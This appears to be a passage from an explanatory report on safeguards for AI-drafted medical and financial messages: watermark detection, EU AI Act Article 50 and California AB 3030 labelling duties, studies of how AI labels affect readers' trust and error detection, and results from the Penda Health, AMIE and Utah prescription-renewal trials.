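where T is the number of tokens tested, g is the number of favoured ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours each time. If γ is one half, text without the watermark should contain about 50% favoured tokens and have a z near 0. A high z means that the text has more favoured tokens than chance would readily produce.

Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 70%, and a nurse then rewrites the second half of the text in her own words. The overall share falls to 60%.

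| Length | z, unedited | z, second half rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 tokens | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 45 tokens | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Text without a watermark reaches a z of 4 by chance about once in 30,000 times, and a z of 2 about once in 44. A hospital that used 2 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 230 of every 10,000 letters its staff wrote themselves. A threshold of 4 would miss the half-rewritten message of 100 tokens and both versions of the shortest message.

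Scattered edits are especially damaging to a watermark because the set of words the software favours at each point depends on the token before it, so changing one word also disturbs the test for the next. Watermarking is also weaker in medical and financial text, where the software has little freedom in wording a dose or an interest rate. If the watermark favours "two" when the right answer is "one", the software must either ignore the watermark for that word or give the patient the wrong instruction.

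Lomba and Roldão report that the Code recommends watermarks for free-form text of more than 200 characters. Two hundred characters is about 35 English words, or roughly the 45 tokens in the last row of the table. A stronger watermark would be easier to detect at that length, but it would move the text further from what the model would otherwise write. The Code also suggests restricting the detection tools for such text to verified experts because the tools are less reliable, so a patient might not be able to test a letter herself.

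Software that tries to detect unmarked machine-generated text is not dependable enough to replace marking. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the Code leaves this method optional because it is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. The supplier could also log its outputs and search the log when someone submits a text to be checked. The Code treats logging as a supplement, and a hospital may not want its supplier to keep its patients' letters.

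A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Readers can use a detected mark to identify a text's source, but not to tell whether the text is correct or whether anyone reviewed it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for suppliers ("providers" in the Act) and for the institutions that use their systems ("deployers"). A hospital that builds its own chatbot and puts it into service under its own name also has a supplier's duties. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* warns that the Article's scope is easy to overstate, since it contains no general duty to label everything a model generates.

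Under the first duty, a supplier must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. The European Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases but expects reminders where users are at greater risk of being misled, such as in health and financial advice. The duty does not apply when staff have properly reviewed a generated reply and sent it themselves, but it is not enough that someone could have stepped in.

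Suppliers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text and make it possible to detect them. This duty applies regardless of the text's subject or whether it is published. It covers a generated summary of a consultation, for example, but not a plain transcript of it. Strictly technical output is exempt if a limited number of staff use it internally and nobody intends to share it outside the company. A drug manufacturer's maintenance instructions might qualify for this exemption, but a batch summary that the manufacturer plans to show to an inspector might not.

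Institutions must put a visible label on generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty covers only text available to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers. The European Commission excludes private professional correspondence, internal documents and a consultant's advice to a client. Its examples of text that needs a label include investor information on a listed company's website and a weather institute's storm warning. The label must be visible at the start, without any special tool.

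Applied to hospitals and banks, the rules work out as follows:

| Generated text | Notice of AI interaction | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply to a patient, sent without review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reply that a nurse reviews and sends | No | Yes | No |
| Loan letter that a credit officer reviews and sends | No | Yes | No |
| Summary of a consultation in a patient's record | No | Yes | No |
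| Public health advice on a hospital's website, unreviewed | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same advice after adequate review, with editorial responsibility | No | Yes | No |

Other duties can still apply to the loan letter. Once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, an institution that uses such a system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. One product can also trigger several duties. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm's website with a realistic AI adviser that assesses customers' stress from their faces and voices and also publishes unreviewed market commentary. This product could fall under every part of Article 50, with responsibility divided between the firm and its supplier.

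Suppliers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had extra time to add machine-readable marks, until 2 December 2026 according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The extension never applied to chatbot notices or visible labels. An institution must also label a covered text that a model generated before 2 August if it publishes the text on or after that date.

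Authorities can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit.

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the rules on marks and visible labels. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part on marking, and the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors had signed the part on labelling. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Organisations that have not signed must show that their own methods are adequate.

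Signing the code leaves some questions open. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that common benchmarks for marking tools do not yet exist, so suppliers will at first rely on their own tests. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) covers the private messages that the EU's labelling duty leaves out. It took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to produce communications about a patient's clinical information. It does not cover messages about appointments, bills or other administrative matters.

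Each covered message needs a disclaimer stating that generative AI produced it. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or video, it must stay on display throughout. In an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. The message must also give clear instructions for contacting a human healthcare provider, an employee or another appropriate person.

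If a hospital in California sends the reply about blood thinners automatically, the reply must therefore include the disclaimer at the top and a way to reach someone. The contact details may matter more to this patient, because she can call to settle any doubt the disclaimer raises before she stops taking her tablets.

These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Once Ana Ruiz has done so, the hospital can send the reply without the disclaimer or the contact instructions. A receptionist's review would not be enough. State licensing authorities enforce the law against hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards enforce it against physicians.

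### When a review removes the label

The EU has a similar exemption for published text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The supplier must still add a machine-readable mark.

California's law does not define "read and reviewed", but the European Commission explains what it considers adequate. Human review means a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Spelling checks, written policies that nobody applies, reviews by software and cursory approvals do not qualify.

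Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public must be able to find their identity and contact details easily. The exemption from labeling also ends if AI substantively changes the text after approval. If a hospital's web editor approves a page on blood thinners and then has a model rewrite it to be easier to read, the hospital has to label the page or review it again.

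One argument for the exemption is that it gives the reader someone to hold to account. An institution might use the label "AI-generated, may contain errors" as an excuse, much as Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. A publisher that omits the label under the exemption has to accept responsibility for the text. This helps when the author of a website is otherwise hard to identify. It helps less with a hospital's letter, since the patient already knows which hospital sent it and the hospital is responsible anyway.

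The exemption also avoids many needless warnings. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, about 70 of 10,000 letters still contained a harmful error after an automated check and a nurse's review. If the hospital put the same warning on every letter, only about one in 140 warnings would appear on a letter with such an error. Patients would have good reason to stop reading the warnings, and some might distrust sound advice. Institutions may also be more willing to pay for a review they would otherwise skip if it lets them omit the label.

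But institutions may pay for only the cheapest review that lets them omit the disclaimer. If a clinic in California generates 500 replies a day and a nurse spends ten seconds on each, she can remove the disclaimer from all of them in less than an hour and a half. The law sets no minimum review time and does not require her to open the patient's record. Even physicians who had time to edit drafted replies missed most of the serious errors planted in them, so some of these 500 patients could receive a dangerous message without a warning or instructions for reaching a person.

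The EU's definition would formally exclude the ten-second review, but an authority would still need evidence of how the review took place, and most of that evidence is in the institution's own files. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories to the code commit to having suitable policies for review and editorial responsibility. The audit trail might show that a reviewer followed such a policy, which the policy alone would not.

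Fact-checking, the minimum under the EU guidelines, would also fail to catch omissions, such as the lack of a warning about blood thinners on a hospital's page about tooth extraction. The wider requirement to examine the substance might cover them, but only if the reviewer thinks about what the page should contain.

Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled page was written by a person, generated and then carefully checked by an expert, or generated and wrongly left unlabelled. The labelling exemption for human-reviewed text is easier to defend for publications, which have a named publisher and many readers who can point out mistakes, than for a medical message that only one patient will read.

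Institutions do not have to use it. A hospital can disclose both the origin and the review by writing "Drafted with AI, reviewed by Ana Ruiz, nurse", and it can keep the phone number. This would not improve a hurried review, but it would give the patient a reason and a way to ask questions.

### What suppliers' terms add

A supplier's contract can require more than the law does. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 15 September 2025 lists healthcare, insurance, finance and legal matters among its high-risk uses. When a customer uses the model for advice or decisions that directly affect members of the public in these fields, a qualified professional must review the output first. If consumers receive the output directly, the customer must also disclose that AI helped to produce it.

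Under these terms, human review does not remove the need for disclosure. A California clinic whose nurse reads every reply does not need a disclaimer under AB 3030, but its contract might still require one. The clinic could argue that a reply the nurse edited and sent no longer comes directly from the model, and the policy is unclear on this point.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and medicine without human review. Neither supplier's policy specifies how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch.

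These terms protect patients and borrowers only indirectly. A supplier can suspend a customer that breaks the terms, but it rarely sees whether a nurse read a letter. A patient generally cannot enforce a contract between the hospital and its supplier. Suppliers also revise their policies, so a hospital has to check the version in force, including when it buys the model through another software company.

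According to Bristows, suppliers that sign the Code also agree to include a contract term prohibiting customers from removing or tampering with machine-readable marks. A hospital that pastes generated text into its own letter template may lose the metadata unintentionally. It should test whether the metadata survives before adopting the template and, if not, keep its own record of the letter's origin.

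## What labels do to the people who read them

Suppose a patient gets a letter marked "Drafted with AI, reviewed by Ana Ruiz, nurse". She might notice the label, trust the letter less, get better at spotting mistakes in it, or act differently, such as by phoning the hospital before she changes her dose. Only the last two can protect her from an error. Most experiments measure whether people notice labels and how much they trust the text, which are easier to ask about in a survey.

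A hospital may owe patients a label on AI-drafted messages even if the label doesn't help anyone catch errors. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them. That is a good reason to use a label, but a hospital that counts the label as a safeguard also needs evidence that it helps people catch errors.

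### Noticing the label

Most people notice a label when an experiment shows them one. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Of those told it was written by AI, 94.6% believed it. Of those told nothing, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

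Some people still miss or forget the label. In the second study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 9.4% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked who had supposedly written the advice they had just read. These participants were paid and had little else to look at, so a worried patient may well overlook a line at the foot of a long message.

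### How much trust a label costs

Reis and colleagues showed all participants the same four exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, on subjects such as giving up smoking. Only the stated source of the advice differed. In the first study, of 1,050 people, those who believed a physician had written the advice rated it 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than those who believed an AI had. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The second study, of 1,230 people in Britain, had similar results.

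Cavalier and colleagues found a smaller effect among 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each message answered a question about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a possible cancer. The researchers varied the disclosed author independently of the actual one. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale when the disclosure named AI rather than a clinician. But patients preferred the replies AI had written by 0.30 points, so the text affected their ratings more than the label did. Overall, 78% were satisfied with messages attributed to AI and 82% with those attributed to a clinician.

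Both studies used text from early versions of ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since. The more recent *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* also found that the source matters less than the message. People found advice more credible when they believed a nurse had given it, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. This is a problem for the patient who takes blood thinners, because the correct advice to keep taking them before a tooth extraction may sound dangerous, while a mistaken instruction to stop may sound sensible. A label that lowers her trust in both equally doesn't help her choose.

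### Mentioning a human reviewer

Reis and colleagues also tested a label close to the ones hospitals might use. They told a third group that an AI chatbot had produced the advice and that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented it. This was the only accurate label, because ChatGPT had drafted the advice and a physician had edited and checked it. The third group rated the advice no more reliable or empathetic than did the group told it came from AI alone.

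Other wording may work better. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted humans and AI working together more when assured that humans would still make the decisions. When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five disclosures, 33% put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This wording presents the doctor as the author, which would be misleading if a model wrote the draft and the doctor only approved it.

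### Less trust is not better judgement

About 70 of the invented hospital's 10,000 letters still contain a harmful error when they reach patients. Suppose a label makes one patient in 20 disregard the letter's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Three or four patients would avoid following harmful advice, but almost 500 would ignore sound advice. To work as a safeguard, a label has to reduce trust in wrong letters more than in correct ones.

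Researchers can measure whether labels help people find mistakes only by showing them both accurate and inaccurate texts. Reis and colleagues and Cavalier and colleagues had physicians check the texts they used for accuracy, and Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in theirs, so none of them could measure this.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 study in which 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment, chosen from four, or no labels. A good judge of arguments would give the flawed comments low ratings.

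| Label | Average rating of flawed comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Participants rated the sound comments about equally under every label. They therefore recognised bad reasoning no better with the AI label than with no label, and much worse with the two labels that presented a person as the main author. Participants who saw those two labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests they read less carefully, but they were just as confident in their ratings.

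The comments were all written by people with AI assistance, so the accurate label was one of the two under which participants judged worst. It also resembles the wording that Duke's patients liked best. A hospital that chooses the label its patients prefer could therefore make them less critical of what they read. But spotting a logical fallacy in a news comment is different from spotting a wrong dose, and people might be more careful with a letter about their own health.

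Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that even a plain AI label can do harm. They showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, four accurate and four misleading. Some of the posts had a red notice above them saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The notice made accurate posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale and misleading ones about 0.7 points more credible. Participants rated the accurate posts about 0.8 points higher than the misleading ones when there was no notice, but about the same when there was one.

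Lin and Zhang suggest that participants associated AI with objectivity, which lent authority to false claims that sounded factual. They know of no earlier study with this pattern and think that favourable attitudes to AI in China may help explain it. The study used only four misleading posts, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, this result and the American experiment together give no reason to expect an AI label to help readers find errors.

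These participants were members of the public. A doctor who receives a labelled letter knows more than they do and may be able to check it, but she may also assume that the nurse named on the label has already done so. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians read unlabelled psychological advice. They could not tell which advice AI had written, but they gave higher ratings to the advice they believed was from an expert. Their beliefs about who wrote the advice may have affected their ratings, but it is equally possible that they attributed the advice they liked to experts. Only an experiment that assigns labels at random could distinguish between these explanations.

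### What readers do

Patients can distrust a letter and still follow it. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, people were less willing to follow advice when they believed AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The researchers also offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. In the AI group, 18.5% saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group and 22.9% of the group told that a doctor had revised the AI's advice. These differences were not statistically significant. Saving a link shows curiosity more than willingness to follow medical advice, but it is an action rather than a stated intention.

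Labels also had little effect on persuasion. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With an AI label, the shift was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% confidence interval from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger). This interval excludes a large reduction but not a small one. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. They also described the author as an "expert AI model", and a plainer label might have had more effect.

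Other studies have mixed results. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the accompanying claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but intention to share the posts by only 0.15 and 0.11. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was AI but were just as willing to use its advice. It also cites work in which labelled arguments were clearly less persuasive.

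Most of these results are what people said in surveys that they would do. It would be more useful for a hospital to measure how many patients phone about a wrong letter and how many phone about a correct one. If one patient in 20 phoned whether or not the letter was right, the invented hospital would receive 500 calls, of which three or four would concern a real error. At five minutes each, the calls would take about 42 hours of staff time, which is a lot per error but much safer than having 500 patients ignore their letters.

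### What happens to text without a label

When only some texts have labels, people may believe the unlabelled ones more. Researchers first observed this with false news, where putting warnings on only some false stories made the others more believable. They called it the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

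AI labels have a similar effect, at least with images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with authentic photographs and half with AI-generated or altered images. In the two groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images had one. The labels lowered belief that the events shown had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and raised belief in the unlabelled images by about a fifth of that amount. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the same experiments, labels on AI images reduced belief in the accompanying posts even when their claims were true.

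A small effect can matter when most text is unlabelled. Suppose a hospital labels the replies its chatbot sends without review but uses the legal exemptions to leave labels off replies a nurse has read. Patients may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the reply. They may already assume this, since Duke's patients were about as satisfied with undisclosed messages as with those attributed to a clinician. If the nurse spent only ten seconds on the draft, the missing label would give patients more confidence in the reply than the review justifies.

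Labelling every generated text would reduce this problem and might also reduce the loss of trust. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A hospital that labels everything might therefore lose less trust than one that labels half its letters, although nobody has tested this with medical text.

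### Getting used to labels

Labelling everything makes people more likely to stop paying attention to the labels through habituation, in which people respond less to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. Only about one letter in 140 from the invented hospital contains a harmful error, so its patients would learn that the label rarely means anything is wrong.

If the hospital labels only the riskiest letters, the label stays rare enough to attract attention, but patients may trust the unlabelled letters too much. Labelling every letter avoids that problem, but patients may then stop noticing the label.

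There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. Nahar and colleagues found that the order of the comments made no difference to the ratings, but the session took about 26 minutes, which is too short to show what months of labelled letters would do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides some evidence on familiarity. In mid-2024, a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about a universal basic income. Stating that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The drop was roughly 0.08 points for the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news, compared with 0.24 for the others.

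Reading one explanation is different from seeing a label every week, but the result suggests that part of the distrust comes from unfamiliarity. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. If it does, patients who have learned that a hospital's letters are reliable and patients who have stopped noticing the label would give the same answers in a satisfaction survey. The hospital could tell the two groups apart by also asking whether the last letter had a label.

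### The incentive to hide AI use

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust, which gives people a reason not to disclose it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people such as managers, professors and analysts, and on organisations such as investment funds. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Those who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people with favourable attitudes to technology.

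People are less willing to see a physician who uses AI, even if only for administration. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated their willingness to make an appointment with a physician. The average was 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 when the physician used it only for administration, and 3.15 when the physician used it for treatment. The differences between the types of use were not statistically significant. A physician who uses AI only for administration therefore has almost as much reason not to disclose it as one who uses it for treatment.

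Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person disclosed it. Whether hiding it does less damage than disclosing it therefore depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose a clinic would lose ten patients if it disclosed its use of AI and 25 if it were exposed. It would lose fewer patients on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure were below 40%. With a 10% chance, the expected loss would be 2.5 patients.

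Telling staff that honesty will benefit them is therefore not enough, because it may not be true. An institution can take the choice away from them by having its software add the label automatically and record any removal in the audit trail. It should also avoid judging staff by satisfaction scores that fall when they disclose, because that would penalise them for following its policy.

### General and specific labels

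A patient who reads the general label "AI-generated, may contain errors" doesn't know what to check and has to guess what the model did. If the label is "We have not checked the dose in this letter against your prescription", she knows to look at the packet. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* attributes this skepticism, in its full title, to readers who "assume full AI automation", which suggests that a label should at least state what a person did.

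Little research has examined whether more specific labels work better. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that little is known about how the amount of detail in a label affects trust in news. Lin and Zhang propose adding a warning that the information has not been independently verified, but they did not test it, and even this warning would not identify which statement needs checking.

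Research on tools for checking answers gives some indirect evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had only the document, some also had passages that software had retrieved from it, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made people faster, but those given explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while reading the whole document might be more accurate for complex ones. A label that links the dose to the prescription is therefore more promising than one that adds a statement from the model that the dose is right.

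Specific labels have two weaknesses. The software has to identify which claims nobody has verified, so it can flag an unchecked dose but not a missing warning that nobody thought to require. If a letter marks one claim as unverified, the patient may also assume that someone has verified the rest, just as people believe an unlabelled post more readily. The hospital could reduce this risk by stating which claims the nurse checked, provided she really checked them.

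### The trial that is missing

None of these experiments measured how many errors professionals catch in letters or reports with different status labels. A trial could test this with nurses who read incoming hospital letters at doctors' practices. The researchers would plant errors in some of the letters and randomly assign each nurse to one of four conditions: no label, "AI-generated", "AI draft, approved by" and a name, or a label that identifies an unverified claim. Software would hold back every letter with a planted error after the nurse had dealt with it, so that none affected a patient.

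The main results would be the share of seeded errors the nurses report and the share of sound letters they wrongly query. Without the second figure, a label that made nurses suspicious of everything would look like a success. The researchers would also record whether each nurse opened the prescription or phoned the hospital, and afterwards ask the nurses what the label had said and how much they trusted the letters. The study would then measure all four outcomes in the same people.

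Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 45%, it would need about 375 readings of flawed letters for each label. If 2% of letters were flawed, that would mean 18,750 letters per label, or 75,000 for all four labels. Forty nurses reading 48 letters a day would finish in about eight weeks. The trial would actually need more readings than this, because results from the same nurse tend to be similar and so provide less information than results from different nurses. Making a fifth of the letters flawed would cut the number of letters needed by nine tenths, but nurses who find errors that often may read more carefully than usual.

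The researchers could also run a first test of habituation by comparing the catch rates at the start and end of the eight weeks. To test the effect on unlabelled text, they could add a group in which only half of the generated letters have labels. For the label that identifies an unverified claim, they should place some errors in that claim and others elsewhere in the letter, to find out whether nurses catch more errors in the labelled claim only by missing more in the rest of the letter.

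## How whole systems have performed, and how to test one

A safeguard that works well alone may add little when combined with others, so an institution needs results for the whole system. Researchers and officials have published such results for three medical systems. In Kenya, a model warns clinicians about possible mistakes. In a Google experiment, physicians had to approve a model's advice before it went to patients. In Utah, a model recommends whether to renew prescriptions. For banks, the British survey measured how widely firms use AI and the Santander experiment tested one system on artificial cases, but neither measured how many errors reached customers.

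### Warnings in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. With its AI Consult tool, a person writes the diagnosis and treatment plan and a model checks them, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Each time an officer completes part of the patient's record, the software sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern, and yellow displays a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

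Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This implies that about 50% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits for which the tool's last rating of the treatment was green.

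The physicians judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have improved their ratings more than their care. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

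The warnings had little effect at first. In the early weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software logged the warnings but hid them. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and told clinicians how their share of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending this way fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards.

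Penda's engineers also made the tool faster during the first month, so the study cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the coaching, the rankings or the faster software. The rankings are also risky because a clinician who rejects a mistaken warning gets a worse score. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting.

### Better records, but not clearly healthier patients

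Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain this difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

A later trial measured patients' health more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible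 range, from 13 fewer failures to one more, is consistent with a small benefit but makes a large one unlikely.

In the same trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. A hospital that measures errors only from its records could therefore see an improvement without knowing whether its patients are healthier. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations or six deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

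### A physician's approval before any advice

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language model system that interviews patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that could ask patients questions but not give them individual diagnoses or treatment advice. A second model checked every reply for such advice and could rewrite the reply up to three times. After the interview, AMIE wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician could edit both, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

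Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same ban on individual advice, and experienced physicians reviewed their work as they did AMIE's. Raters found no individual advice in 90% of AMIE's conversations, compared with 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72% for the early-career physicians. Only one rater assessed each conversation, and what counts as individual advice is partly a matter of opinion.

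After the physician's edits and decision, raters also judged the overall quality of the case favourably more often for AMIE (68%) than for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (43%) or the early-career physicians (35%). But the clinicians were new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all of its authors.

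When physicians reviewed AMIE's work, their edits improved the quality of its diagnoses in only 7% of cases and reduced it in 22%. Raters also thought that the physicians had edited the patient's message inappropriately, or failed to make a needed edit, in 43% of cases. After reading the edits, the researchers concluded that physicians did correct details that AMIE had invented. AMIE's diagnoses were already fairly accurate, so there was more room to make them worse than there would have been with a weak model. The physicians had no special training for the task, and they may have had different priorities from the raters.

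Raters scored the notes before and after the physicians edited them, so the study can isolate the effect of the edits. It doesn't show how much the second model contributed, because AMIE never ran without it. AMIE's prompt also included an instruction not to give advice, and that instruction alone might have prevented most of it.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a later version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. It could suggest possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with their own clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and was told to stop it if someone might come to harm, or if the patient became very distressed or asked to end it. No conversation had to be stopped for safety. The study had no comparison group for this result, and it excluded emergencies, known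 pregnancies and mental health complaints. The supervising physicians were also told to correct AMIE's errors after each conversation, so conversations that were not stopped may still have contained errors.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions and will eventually do so without a physician approving each one. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived the legal requirements that would have blocked it and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

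*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes software that reviews a patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions. A fixed rule limits it to about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD medication and injections. The software sends uncertain cases to a physician. At first, physicians also review the renewals it recommends, but after 250 prescriptions in a class of medication, it can renew prescriptions in that class without this review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead describes a review of the first 250 patients, which would be a much weaker safeguard if it meant 250 across all classes.

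In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the hand-overs. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that the reviewing physician disagreed with. Doctronic had previously told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases that the company had reviewed itself.

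A physician who disagreed with the AI may only have wanted a blood test first, so a disagreement does not always mean the patient would have come to harm. Agreement is weak evidence of safety if the physician saw the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has since begun an independent review.

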